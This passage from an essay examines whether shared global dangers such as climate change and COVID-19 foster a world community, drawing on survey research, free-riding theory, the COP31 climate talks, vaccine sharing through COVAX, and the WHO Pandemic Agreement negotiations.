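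*The Anthropocene Consensus* (Uchaev, 2021), an essay by a Russian student of international relations, cites the British government's Stern Review for a 9.5 percent chance of human extinction this century. This misreads the review, in which Nicholas Stern assumed a yearly extinction risk of one in a thousand, from any cause, to decide how much weight to give future generations. Over a hundred years, that assumed risk comes to 9.5 percent. For a few countries, though, climate change is an existential threat. A United Nations report quoted by Health Policy Watch says that on low-lying islands "the collapse of habitability has already begun".

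### Smog and lifeboats

In *Risk Society* (1986), published soon after the Chernobyl reactor exploded, the German sociologist Ulrich Beck argued that people in industrial countries increasingly quarrel over who bears the dangers of production, as well as who gets the wealth. Poverty depends on social rank, he wrote, but "smog is democratic", and dangers eventually reach even the people who profit from them.

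Beck later applied this to the whole world. The historian Benedict Anderson had described nations as imagined communities, whose members will never meet but picture themselves as one people, partly because they read the same newspapers. Beck thought global dangers might do something similar for humanity. No state can deal with such a danger alone, and television regularly shows people its distant victims. People who cannot get away from one another then have to take account of one another. Beck called the result a world community of risk. He expected necessity to bring its members together first and a sense of obligation to follow, so they did not need to be fond of each other at the start. This resembles what Arendt called negative solidarity, but Beck was much more hopeful about where it would lead.

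Dipesh Chakrabarty, a historian at the University of Chicago, made a more cautious claim in his 2009 essay *The Climate of History*. He argued that humans had become a geological force by warming the planet, so historians needed the history of the species, as well as that of empires and capitalism, to explain the present. But he recognized that nobody experiences being a species the way people experience being a worker or a Bengali. He therefore proposed a "negative universal history", in which a shared sense of catastrophe gives people reason to approach politics globally while leaving their differences as they are, and he explicitly rejected "the myth of a global identity". The essay argues for no more than shared alarm and some joint action, though people often cite it as a case for one humanity.

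Chakrabarty also wrote that the rich would have no lifeboats in this crisis. Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg of Lund University replied in 2014 that they would. They pointed out that Hurricane Katrina had affected the black and white neighbourhoods of New Orleans very differently, and that rising seas threaten Bangladesh far more than the Netherlands. They also objected to blaming all of humanity for what a small part of it had done. Figures in the Stimson Center's *Great Powers Have Lost the Plot* (2024) support this objection. In 2021 the richest tenth of the world's people accounted for nearly half of emissions, and the poorest half for only 12 percent.

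In a 2014 essay, Chakrabarty asked his critics to imagine a fairer world with the same number of people and the same cheap fossil fuels. People would share wealth more evenly, but the climate crisis would be worse, because hundreds of millions more would have cars and air conditioning. The Stimson figures imply that total emissions would be almost five times as high if everyone emitted as much as the richest tenth do now. Capitalism and empire may explain who burned the fuel, but warming depends on the total amount burned.

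Chakrabarty is right that justice alone would not stop the warming. But his reply is about what causes the danger, so it doesn't answer the objection about lifeboats, which is about who can escape it. Even if a Dutch banker and a Bangladeshi farmer both accepted everything he says, the banker could still pay for a sea wall and the farmer could not.

### One percent of income

Surveys can show whether ordinary people feel the obligation that Beck expected. The largest is *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (2024), by Peter Andre, Teodora Boneva and colleagues, which used the Gallup World Poll to survey nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Interviewers asked whether people would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming. Sixty-nine percent said yes, and another 6 percent said they would give a smaller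 amount. The share willing to give 1 percent averaged 78 percent in the poorest fifth of countries and 62 percent in the richest fifth. Eighty-nine percent of all respondents wanted their government to do more.

The interviewers also asked people to guess how many of their compatriots would give the 1 percent. The average guess was 43 percent, 26 points too low, and people in every country underestimated one another. In the threshold games with students, paying could be a mistake if even one stranger might not pay. Andre and colleagues likewise found that people who expected others to give were more willing to give themselves. Much of the apparent indifference to the climate could therefore be a misunderstanding, which governments could reduce by publishing how many people would give.

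The gap may also exist because people describe themselves as they would like to be, but answer for their neighbours based on how they remember people behaving when they have to pay.

People might also agree to a monthly payment to fight global warming without caring about foreigners, since the money could stay in their own country. In *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (2025), Adrien Fabre, Thomas Douenne and Linus Mattauch asked about a scheme that would send money abroad. It would cap the world's emissions, make companies buy permits to pollute, and divide the proceeds equally among all adults. Each would receive about $30 a month, enough to lift some 700 million people out of extreme poverty. Because Americans use more fuel than most people, the typical American would lose about $85 a month even after receiving the payment. After learning what the scheme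 would cost them, 54 percent of Americans and 76 percent of people in the four European countries surveyed supported it.

Fabre and colleagues checked whether people were just giving the respectable answer. In one test, they showed people a list of policies and asked only how many they supported, so that no one had to reveal which ones. Some lists included the global scheme and others did not, and the difference in the average number of policies supported gives an estimate of the scheme's support. Support estimated this way was about as high as the support people stated openly. Slightly smaller shares, 51 percent of Americans and 69 percent of Europeans, were willing to sign a petition for the scheme.

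Such results are the best evidence so far of anything like a world community, because people are agreeing to lose money so that strangers can gain it. They are also stronger evidence than the world-government polls that Speer cited, which didn't mention any cost to respondents. But the people surveyed have not yet had to pay. Voters in Washington State, who are unusually liberal for Americans, rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a carbon fee in 2018, both by wide margins. In 2021, Swiss voters narrowly rejected a law that would have raised the price of petrol and flights. Two years later, 59 percent of them approved a climate law that relied on subsidies. Before each of these votes, opponents had months to tell people what the policy would cost, which they can't do before a survey.

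Survey support is also weak evidence of people's priorities. Someone may sincerely support the global scheme and still vote for a candidate who opposes it, because she cares more about rents and hospitals. In the early 1980s, many people who wanted to freeze the arms race voted for Reagan. The surveys are still evidence against the common excuse that voters would never accept paying foreigners. Many voters seem willing to accept it if their leaders arrange it and other countries do their share, but few seem to be demanding it.

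### Ten countries and $100 billion

Even a government that believed all these surveys would have a reason not to cut its emissions. Suppose ten countries of equal size cause all the world's emissions, and cutting them would cost each country $100 billion a year. Each country's cut would prevent $300 billion of damage, spread evenly over all ten, so the country would pay $100 billion to spare itself $30 billion.

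| Other countries that cut | Yearly gain if this country cuts too | Yearly gain if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | –$70 billion | 0 |
| 5 | $80 billion | $150 billion |
| 9 | $200 billion | $270 billion |

Each country is $70 billion better off doing nothing, whatever the others do. If all ten do nothing, they gain nothing, although each could have gained $200 billion if all had acted. This is the simplest form of free-riding. The ozone treaty avoided it because the United States gained even if it made cuts alone, and trade limits changed the costs and benefits for everyone else.

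A one-in-ten share of the benefit is fairly realistic for a large country. In 2018 Katharine Ricke and colleagues estimated that each extra tonne of carbon dioxide does about $417 of damage worldwide, including $86 in India and $48 in the United States. Their margins of error are very wide, and other methods give much lower totals. The estimates also suggest that a few cold countries, including Russia and Canada, might gain from some warming, which would give them even less reason to act.

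In the example, the outcome could also improve without anyone becoming more generous. If the cost of cutting emissions fell from $100 billion to $25 billion, each country would cut them out of self-interest, because its own share of the benefit is $30 billion. Something similar has been happening with electricity. Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026) reports that since 2015 renewable capacity has grown three times as fast as expected, and solar power seven times as fast. A Pakistani farmer who installs solar panels because they are cheaper than diesel helps the rest of the world even if he doesn't intend to.

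### From Kyoto to Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 looked like a step towards a common authority because it set binding targets, but governments could avoid the penalty for missing them. Industrialized countries had to bring their emissions, on average, about 5 percent below the 1990 level between 2008 and 2012. A country that missed its target would have the shortfall, plus another 30 percent, deducted from its next allowance. However, governments negotiated that allowance themselves and could refuse to have one.

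The Kyoto Protocol set no emissions targets for China and India, because they were poorer and had done less to cause the problem. The United States Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that left developing countries out, and President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011. Its environment minister said staying would have meant spending 14 billion Canadian dollars on other countries' spare allowances. The countries that remained met their joint target, but mainly because the economies of the former Soviet bloc had collapsed soon after 1990. Between 1990 and 2012, the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half.

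The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets for a few countries, and several of them left. The Paris Agreement of 2015 replaced these with non-binding targets that each country chooses for itself, so almost every country joined, including China and India. A government must submit a plan every five years and report on its progress, but it need not carry the plan out. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) notes that most governments submitted their latest plans late and that several had not submitted one. The agreement has so far reduced emissions too little.

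The shortfall in emissions cuts is known fairly precisely. The United Nations Environment Programme's latest estimates, as reported by the Mail & Guardian, measure the gap between the cuts countries have pledged and those that would limit peak warming to 1.7 or 1.8°C and might bring it back to 1.5°C by 2100.

| Cut in world emissions compared with 2025 | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | 18 percent | 45 percent |
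| Pledged | 5 to 8 percent | 11 to 15 percent |

Greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were about 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. This was 0.1 billion less than the year before, a difference too small to show whether emissions are still rising. If countries fully delivered their pledges, warming would reach about 2.6 degrees. That is well above the Paris Agreement's goals of staying well below 2 degrees and trying for 1.5, but much less than the 4 degrees or more that forecasters expected before the agreement. The agreement and cheap solar panels probably helped each other, so nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to each.

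Donald Trump took the United States out of the Paris Agreement in 2020, Joe Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump left again in January 2026. Trump has also ordered the country to leave the 1992 UN climate convention. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025. According to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026), that was 70 percent of the growth among countries whose emissions went up. The increase equals only about a quarter of one percent of world emissions. The withdrawal will do more damage if it leads other governments to do less, as the climate scientist Johan Rockström expects.

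Free-riding does not fully explain what the US government has done. A free-rider benefits when other countries cut emissions, but the Trump administration has pressed them to do less. It has also told power companies to keep coal plants open past their planned closing dates, which can cost American customers money. The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued in 2020 that climate policy depends mostly on conflicts within countries, between people who would gain from it and people who would lose, and that governments give less weight to other countries' efforts than free-riding theory predicts. Their argument fits the American policy reversals, which followed elections. It also fits Saudi Arabia, which faces the same danger as its customers but would lose oil sales if they cut emissions.

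### What to triple

Money for poorer countries is a more direct test of community, because the people who pay are not the ones it mainly protects. In 2009 rich countries promised to provide $100 billion a year by 2020. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, counted $83 billion in 2020 and $116 billion in 2022, the first year the goal was met. Most of the public money came as loans. In 2024 the members of the Paris Agreement set a new goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035 and called for a total of $1.3 trillion a year from public and private sources.

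The funds for people already harmed by climate change are much smaller. The fund for loss and damage pays for harm that poor countries can no longer prevent, and is the closest thing in world politics to Alder rebuilding the houses in Birch. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports that 119 countries had asked it for about $2.8 billion by November 2026. The fund had set aside $250 million for its first round. Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026) reports that donors pledged about $50 million that month to a different fund, which helps poor countries adapt and aims to raise $1.2 billion by 2029.

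At the 2025 climate conference in Belém, Brazil, governments agreed to triple the money for adaptation by 2035. A year later, in Antalya, Turkey, they could not agree on what amount to triple, according to the Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026).

The American delegation did not attend the climate conference in Belém, its first absence since 1992. The remaining governments adopted a decision whose title includes the words "Uniting humanity in a global mobilization against climate change", according to C2ES, an American climate policy group. The decision contained no plan for giving up fossil fuels, although many delegations had asked for one. Simon Stiell, the United Nations climate chief, told delegates that the conference had shown climate cooperation to be "alive and kicking" (Stiell 2025, *Simon Stiell closing speech*).

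The COP31 talks in Antalya went worse. The first draft of the main declaration, on 16 November 2026, called for faster action to phase out fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia wanted targets for carbon capture, which traps carbon dioxide from chimneys and so lets people keep burning oil and coal. Russia ruled out any mention of fossil fuels, and later drafts left them out. Business Standard's *Failure of COP31 talks exposes hard limits of climate cooperation* (2026) reports that about 130 countries tried to tone down the carbon capture language and strengthen the part on fossil fuels. On 22 November, two days after the conference should have ended, the European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others refused to sign a text that did not mention fossil fuels, the main cause of climate change.

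The rules made this outcome likely. Members of the ozone treaty can tighten its limits by a two-thirds vote, but the climate convention's members have never agreed on a voting rule, so they decide by consensus. Even 130 governments that agree with one another cannot bind the rest. Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale* points out that a single country can therefore block a decision.

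Accounts differ on who was to blame for the collapse of COP31. Turkish officials told Hürriyet Daily News that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and that the Europeans then objected to a separate point about trade. The Centre for Science and Environment, a think tank in Delhi, blamed rich countries for refusing to discuss money. The African negotiators disliked the text too, but allAfrica's *COP31 Collapses As Nations Disagree Over Fossil Fuel Transition* reports that they were ready to accept it to keep the talks alive.

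Some of the coverage exaggerated the collapse. The National's *Climate talks collapse without deal at Cop31 in Turkey* (2026) called it the first summit without a headline deal since Copenhagen in 2009, but Alden Meyer, who has followed these talks for decades, told Bloomberg that several other summits had also ended without such a declaration. Delegates did settle 36 smaller items, including rules for carbon markets. Agreement between states has survived in a weak form that any of them can leave, but it has not led to an authority that can bind them.

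### Picturing an end

Explanations based on free-riding and domestic quarrels focus on interests, while Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, focus on how people imagine time. Macrosecuritization means getting states to treat a danger as a threat to humanity as a whole that justifies extraordinary measures. Uchaev and Kvartalnov argue that every attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or the climate has failed, partly because of a hidden assumption of modern politics that history will go on indefinitely. The sovereign state depends on this assumption because it promises to outlast everyone who lives in it. Calling a danger existential implies that humanity's time may run out, which also casts doubt on the state. Officials therefore tend to "eternalize" the danger, treating it as something humanity can live with forever. Uchaev and Kvartalnov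 study two cases, the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate talks from 1987 to 1992.

The documents of that second period do show such a change. In 1988 a conference of scientists and officials in Toronto declared that humanity's experiment on the atmosphere could have effects "second only to a global nuclear war". In March 1989, 24 governments signed a declaration in The Hague calling for a new United Nations authority on the atmosphere that could take effective decisions even without unanimous agreement. This was the third step, or very near it, though the United States, the Soviet Union and China did not sign. The convention that governments adopted three years later aimed to hold greenhouse gases at a safe level while economic development continued, but it created no such authority.

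Tuvalu, a country of about 10,000 people on nine low Pacific islands, shows how strong the habit of eternalizing can be. In 2023 it amended its constitution to say that the state will exist in perpetuity, even if it loses its land to the sea. The amendment also has a practical purpose, because a state that still legally exists can keep its fishing rights.

The theory has two weaknesses. First, the officials may have read the science correctly, since most researchers did not think, and still do not think, that warming will end humanity. Second, if a sense of limitless time were the obstacle, people who expect the world to end should care more about the climate. In 2013, the political scientists David Barker and David Bearce found the opposite in the United States. People who believed in the Second Coming were less likely to want government action on warming, apparently because they saw little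 point in protecting a future they did not expect. Uchaev and Kvartalnov could answer that a date set by God differs from a catastrophe that people can prevent. That seems fair, but it means that people must believe they can prevent the catastrophe as well as know that time is short.

In an earlier article about nuclear weapons, Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2023) argued that taking the end of the world seriously pushes states towards a hierarchy above them, while ignoring it makes nuclear war more likely. Uchaev's 2021 essay is far more hopeful than either article. He proposes that people everywhere accept human survival as an absolute value by which they would judge all others. Liberals and traditionalists can always attack each other's values, but freedom, tradition and order all require living people. A consensus on survival would not require countries to share a religion or a form of government,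 but it would limit sovereignty, because each government's conduct would concern its neighbours.

Uchaev moves too quickly from the claim that survival is necessary for every other good to the claim that it matters more than all of them. Food is necessary for every other pleasure, yet people still skip lunch to finish a game of chess. He says that once survival is absolute, it makes no sense to ask how much to spend on it, but a government that cared about nothing else would still have to divide its money between climate change, pandemics and asteroids. He also thinks free-riding cannot be the main problem, because an existential danger threatens every state and reducing it is plainly in the interest of all. But the ten countries in the example have a common interest too, and each still does better by leaving the cuts to the others.

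The surveys give his hope some support, since in most countries, whatever their religion or government, majorities say they would give up income for the climate. His account of how the idea would spread is weaker, because it depends on intellectuals persuading officials. In a later article, he and Kvartalnov write that the state system pushes officials to treat such dangers as permanent. In his essay, published in September 2021, five months before Russia invaded Ukraine, he suggested that Russia might host a world summit on human survival.

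## COVID-19

COVID-19 reached almost every country within three months, whereas climate change does its damage over decades. By early April 2020, governments had told about half the world's people to stay at home. Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system* puts the toll at 20 million deaths or more and over 10 trillion dollars in lost output. That many deaths is about one person in 390, and most of the dead were old, so the pandemic was not an existential threat.

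The pandemic is still a useful test of the realists' hope, because almost everyone faced the same danger at the same time and knew that everyone else did too. The danger was also vivid enough to meet Niebuhr's complaint about ultimate perils, since people could see its effects in the empty streets. Fagley's objection did not seem to apply either, because a virus belongs to no country.

COVID-19 may be a slightly unfair test, because a deadlier disease might have frightened people into more unity. But governments stopped selling one another masks in March 2020, when they were probably most frightened because nobody knew how many people the virus would kill.

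### Masks and genomes

At the end of February 2020, Italy asked the other members of the European Union for protective equipment, and at first none of them sent any. In the first week of March, France requisitioned its masks and Germany banned exports of masks and gloves, even to Italy. By late April, the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and customs territories that were restricting exports, mostly of medical goods, because of the pandemic.

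A government could care about other countries and still ban mask exports. Suppose a country makes more masks than it needs this month but may run short next month. If it expects its neighbours to keep trading, it can sell the surplus and buy masks back later. Once it suspects they will stop, it has to keep the surplus, and its ban gives the next country a reason to do the same. The students in the threshold games faced a similar problem.

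Scientists behaved differently. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) recounts that Chinese researchers put the virus's genome in a public database in early January 2020, which helped others develop vaccines quickly. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai released it on 11 January through a colleague in Sydney, and the American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later. Chinese officials had told laboratories not to publish, and they closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the day after the release. The Associated Press later found that government laboratories had decoded the genome more than a week before its release.

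Researchers continued to share their work across borders. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, ran a drug trial called Solidarity that soon covered 405 hospitals in 30 countries. In June 2020 a British trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The researchers announced the result immediately, and doctors anywhere could use it the same day.

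This large-scale scientific cooperation across borders saved many lives. It was easier than sharing masks or vaccines, because a laboratory that publishes a genome still has it, while a country that gave away masks or vaccines had fewer for its own people. Scientists still risked losing credit to a rival and, in Zhang's case, getting into trouble with the government.

### Two billion doses

COVAX was the main attempt to share vaccines fairly. WHO and two international vaccine organizations, Gavi and CEPI, set it up in 2020 to buy vaccines for all countries together. Rich members would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for those of 92 poorer countries. No member would receive enough for more than 20 percent of its people until all had been offered that much. Joining also protected governments while nobody knew which vaccines would work, since a government that had backed a failed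 vaccine would still get some of a successful one.

Vaccines gave rich countries a way to protect themselves separately from a shared danger. Their governments could order from several companies in case one vaccine failed. Anthony So and Joshua Woo calculated in the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, that governments had reserved about 7.5 billion doses by mid-November 2020, before any Western regulator had approved a vaccine. Just over half of those doses were for rich countries, which had 14 percent of the world's people.

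Manufacturers mostly filled the earliest orders first, and COVAX was still raising money when richer buyers signed their contracts. COVAX also relied heavily on one supplier, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in March 2021, the Indian government halted most vaccine exports, and COVAX received no more doses from there until November. The rounded figures below, from Gavi and the research group Our World in Data, show how far deliveries fell behind.

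| | COVAX's planned total | Doses COVAX had delivered | People with at least one dose, rich countries | People with at least one dose, poorest countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of June 2021 | 337 million | about 90 million | about half | about 1 percent |
| End of 2021 | 2 billion | over 900 million | about three-quarters | under 10 percent |
| End of 2023, when COVAX closed | – | nearly 2 billion | about four-fifths | about a third |

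COVAX came close to its target, but two years late. Weak clinics and people no longer wanting the vaccine explain some of the remaining gap, but in 2021 the main problem was a shortage of doses. Canada had ordered enough to vaccinate its population several times over and still claimed 1.9 million early doses from COVAX, as the rules allowed.

In May 2021 American regulators approved vaccination for children aged 12 to 15. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, asked rich countries to give such doses to COVAX instead. Andrew Levin and colleagues had estimated in 2020 that the virus killed about 0.01 percent of infected 25-year-olds and 4.6 percent of infected 75-year-olds, and the risk for children was lower still. If a 25-year-old and a 75-year-old are equally likely to catch the virus, and the vaccine protects both equally well, vaccinating the older person prevents about 460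 times as many deaths. Rich countries vaccinated their teenagers anyway, understandably, since their leaders answered to those teenagers' parents. In a world community, governments would have counted a Kenyan grandmother's death as equal to a death at home and vaccinated her before any healthy teenager of their own.

In 2022, Sam Moore and colleagues used a model of 152 countries to estimate that about 1.3 million fewer people would have died by the end of 2021 if governments had distributed the same vaccines by population rather than wealth. If rich countries had also kept their restrictions for longer to make up for slower vaccination, the reduction in deaths could have reached 3.8 million. The researchers assumed that poor countries could have used the doses as they arrived and that people would have accepted them, which was not true everywhere.

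The same year, Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccines prevented nearly 20 million deaths in their first year, and that reaching COVAX's target of 20 percent coverage in every country by the end of 2021 would have prevented another 157,000. Reaching WHO's target of 40 percent would have prevented about 600,000. These figures are much lower than Moore's, partly because both targets would have left most of the inequality in place. Both models depend on death counts that are poor in many low-income countries, so their exact figures are unreliable. Even so, both imply that wider sharing would have saved at least a hundred thousand lives, and perhaps over a million.

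Donors can fairly reply that they did much more than talk. They gave COVAX more than $10 billion, including $4 billion that the US Congress approved in December 2020, when Donald Trump was still president. Gavi estimates that COVAX prevented 2.7 million deaths in poorer countries. The United States also gave away nearly 700 million doses, more than any other country. Donors hoped to slow the spread of new variants that might reach them, but no treaty obliged them to give.

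The timing of vaccine donations makes them weaker evidence of community. Most governments donated doses after they had enough for their own people, and in December 2021 poorer countries turned down more than 100 million, mainly because the doses were about to expire.

### What people felt

Governments may have hoarded because they misjudged their voters, as many people seem to misjudge one another's willingness to pay to protect the climate. Researchers would ideally have questioned the same people before, during and after the pandemic to find out whether it changed their loyalties. Very few did, but several large studies cover part of the period.

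*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on national parochialism, the tendency to cooperate more readily with compatriots than with foreigners. In December 2018, a year before the outbreak, 18,411 people each received ten units of money and decided how many to give to a partner, who would receive double. If both partners gave everything, each would end with 20 units instead of 10, but each would earn more by keeping their own units, whatever the other did. Everyone made 12 such decisions, with partners who were compatriots, foreigners or of unknown nationality.

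On average, people in all 42 countries gave more to compatriots than to others, and the difference was statistically clear in 39. It was small, at 0.22 standard deviations, which means a random gift to a compatriot would be larger than a random gift to somebody else roughly 56 times in 100. Most players were not using real money, but in the three countries where some were, payment made no difference. People seemed to favour their compatriots rather than want to hurt foreigners. The bias was no stronger in countries with a heavier burden of infectious disease, so there was no sign that long exposure to disease had closed people off from foreigners or drawn them together. The experiment cannot show what the pandemic did, but it suggests that national loyalty was a mild preference that leaders might have overcome.

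*National identity predicts public health support during a global pandemic* (Van Bavel, Cichocka and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey, begun in April 2020, of how 49,968 people in 67 countries were responding to the virus. People who saw their nationality as an important part of who they were reported keeping their distance more, washing more carefully and supporting restrictions more strongly. Each extra point of national identification, on a scale from 0 to 10, was associated with scores about 0.13 points higher on similar scales for these three outcomes. Phone location data from 42 countries also showed that people had cut their movements more where national identification had been stronger (a correlation of –0.40 between identification and movement).

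Dang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The relationship between national identity and public health support*, reanalysed the data and think the effect is much smaller. Most people had rated their own behaviour very highly, perhaps to look respectable. When Dang and colleagues grouped people by those ratings, the link with national identity shrank or disappeared within most groups. This objection is weaker than it looks, because grouping people by the outcome shrinks almost any real link. Among children of nearly the same height, for example, age will seem to have little to do with height. Their better objection is that the correlation with movement fell to –0.29, and was no longer statistically significant, once they allowed for countries' levels of wealth, health and education. With only 42 countries, that leaves the question open.

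If the link is real, loyalty to one's own country may have helped people fight a global danger, which is awkward for the hope that such danger creates a world community. Someone who stayed at home in Lyon to protect the French also made the virus a little less likely to reach Lahore. However, the surveys took place at one moment, so they cannot show whether the pandemic strengthened that loyalty. They also included no questions about loyalty to humanity.

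For *Identifying with all humanity predicts cooperative health behaviors and helpful responding*, Barragan, Oliveira and colleagues (2021) surveyed 2,537 people in 87 countries and territories between April and June 2020. The survey measured identification with all humanity, or how closely a person feels bound to people everywhere, with questions such as how much someone wants to help when bad things happen to people all over the world. It also asked about following WHO's advice and about four imagined dilemmas. In one, a family of three has ten disposable masks and a local hospital urgently needs some. In another, a driver on a lonely road finds a stranger with symptoms of COVID-19.

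People who identified more with humanity gave more helpful answers on all five measures, even after the researchers allowed for age, education, loyalty to nation and community, and several other factors. The results imply that someone one standard deviation above average would give about half a mask more (12 percent) and would have about a 79 percent chance of driving the stranger to hospital, compared with 73 percent for an average person. Barragan and Meltzoff (2023), in *Prosociality and health*, later found a similar link among Americans between identifying with humanity and both wearing masks and keeping a distance.

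These findings are encouraging, but they test solidarity across borders only indirectly. The hospital was local, and nothing in the dilemmas suggested that the stranger was foreign. The respondents were also volunteers describing their own intentions, and 72 percent were graduates. Kind people may simply say yes to both sets of questions.

An experiment can test whether feeling a bond with humanity makes people more helpful, or whether helpful people are simply more likely to feel it. *Does Activating the Human Identity Improve Health-Related Behaviors During COVID-19?* (Sparkman, Kleive and Ngu, 2022) reports two experiments, with 675 participants in total, that tried to strengthen this bond. In the first, some students looked at a picture of the earth and wrote about what they had in common with people all over the world, while others looked at geometric shapes and wrote about triangles.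 The students could then help to raise money for face masks by doing a dull search through lists of numbers. Across the two experiments, the exercise slightly strengthened participants' bond with humanity, by 0.21 to 0.27 standard deviations. It did not increase their concern for others, their intention to take precautions or the help they gave. Writing for three minutes is a much weaker experience than living through a pandemic, but the result is a reason not to assume that people who feel closer to humanity will do more for it.

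*Superordinate identities and self-transcendent emotions* (Wlodarczyk, Méndez and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 403 people in Spain and Chile in September 2020 and again in November. Participants identified less with all humanity than with their community or country, and their identification with humanity fell in both countries between the surveys. *Self-transcendent emotions and global identity in the context of a global threat* (Méndez, Wlodarczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar fall of 0.15 standard deviations in a related measure among 224 Chileans. These appear to be the same Chileans as in the first study, so the second result is hardly independent confirmation.

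Unity weakened between the two surveys while the peril was still growing, whereas Niebuhr thought that unity dissolves when the peril passes. The death toll in Spain rose from about 32,000 to 45,500 over that period. The Chileans' sense of threat hardly changed, so a loss of fear does not explain their weaker bond with humanity. Greater fear in September also did not predict a stronger bond in November. The decline was small, though, and Chile was holding a referendum on its constitution that autumn, which may have drawn people's attention to their own country. The first survey also came six months into the pandemic, so identification with humanity could have jumped in March and still have been above its old level in November.

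Other work points to a gap between feeling and action. In *Shared fate was associated with sustained cooperation during the COVID-19 pandemic*, people felt that they shared their fate with humanity more than with their neighbours, but they were readier to cooperate with a neighbour than with a foreigner. The study also followed people over time. Among those who felt a strong and steady shared fate with humanity, willingness to help a foreigner in need grew as the pandemic went on, which is the most encouraging finding for the realists. *Exposure to COVID-19 is associated with increased altruism* found that people more exposed to the disease were more generous, mostly towards local causes. Wlodarczyk and colleagues note that gifts for the country or the world were about half as large.

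*Global human identification*, an editorial introducing a collection of such studies, notes that prejudice against people from China generally rose during the pandemic. In a Canadian study it describes, people who saw themselves as global citizens showed the least prejudice.

### Whose virus?

People can blame somebody for a virus even though it has no will of its own. On 12 March 2020 a spokesman for China's foreign ministry suggested that the American army might have brought the disease to Wuhan, where doctors first found it. Four days later President Trump began calling it the "Chinese virus". Later that month the G7 foreign ministers failed to agree on a joint statement because the Americans insisted on the words "Wuhan virus". The United Nations Security Council took until July to call for a ceasefire in the world's wars during the pandemic, largely because the United States and China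 could not agree on whether to mention WHO.

The quarrel did more harm when it began to affect research into the virus's origin. Most virologists who have studied the question think the virus probably passed from animals to people, perhaps at a Wuhan market. Others suspect an accident at one of the city's laboratories, which worked with related viruses. An international team visited Wuhan in early 2021 with Chinese scientists and judged an accident "extremely unlikely", but Tedros said the possibility needed more investigation and that the team had struggled to get raw data. China then rejected a second inquiry that would have inspected laboratories. In June 2025 WHO's expert group reported that most of the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not provided the information the group requested.

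By then each government had an official account of the virus's origin that suited it. In April 2025 the White House put up a web page presenting a laboratory leak as the truth, and the Chinese government published a paper suggesting that the virus might have started in the United States. Both countries had lost many people to the virus and would benefit from knowing how to prevent the next one. But China risked blame and demands for compensation if an inquiry traced the outbreak to its laboratories or markets, and American leaders had their own failures to explain. Fagley's objection therefore also applies to disasters that nobody intended, because each government can still gain by persuading people that another country caused them.

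### A sample today for a vaccine tomorrow

In May 2025, WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding and the first of its kind. In the deciding committee, 124 countries voted for it, none voted against, and 11 abstained. KBIA reports that supporters won the vote only by leaving the most contentious details to a later annex, which will cover how countries share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens and what they get in return.

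*WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal*, an article in Rebel News, a Canadian outlet hostile to the treaty, summarizes the main bargain. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20 percent of the vaccines, drugs and tests they produce. They would donate at least half of that share and provide the rest at affordable prices. The agreement does not let WHO order a country to lock down or vaccinate its people. The treaty cannot open for signature until the annex is ready, so it is not yet binding.

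The negotiators are stuck on a problem of timing similar to the one Baruch and Gromyko faced. A country that finds a new virus has something vaccine companies want, but only until it uploads the genome. The vaccines it hopes to receive in exchange will arrive months later, during an emergency, when the governments of the countries that make them will be most tempted to keep them. Suerie Moon, a global health scholar in Geneva, told KBIA that poorer countries want "ironclad guarantees" because of their "very bitter memories" of COVID-19. Some want to keep the data in a database open only to users who have signed contracts with WHO. Richer countries worry that this would slow research.

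Poorer countries have reason to think that withholding virus samples can work. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of bird flu to WHO after learning that an Australian company had used one to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. Four years later WHO's members agreed on a system under which companies that use its flu network promise some of their products in return. But if researchers had needed to negotiate contracts in January 2020, they might have lost valuable time. Registering companies in advance would remove much of that delay, so the two sides' demands are more compatible than they sound.

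Progress has still been slow. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that in September 2026, after the original deadline of May 2026 had passed, delegates were still discussing which pathogens the pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) system should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part. Ramakrishnan writes for the Third World Network, which campaigns for poorer countries, and describes the mood as calm and the positions as converging. After another two weeks of talks in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave the new target as May 2027. According to Rebel News, Tedros told delegates that the deadline was the next pandemic, not May.

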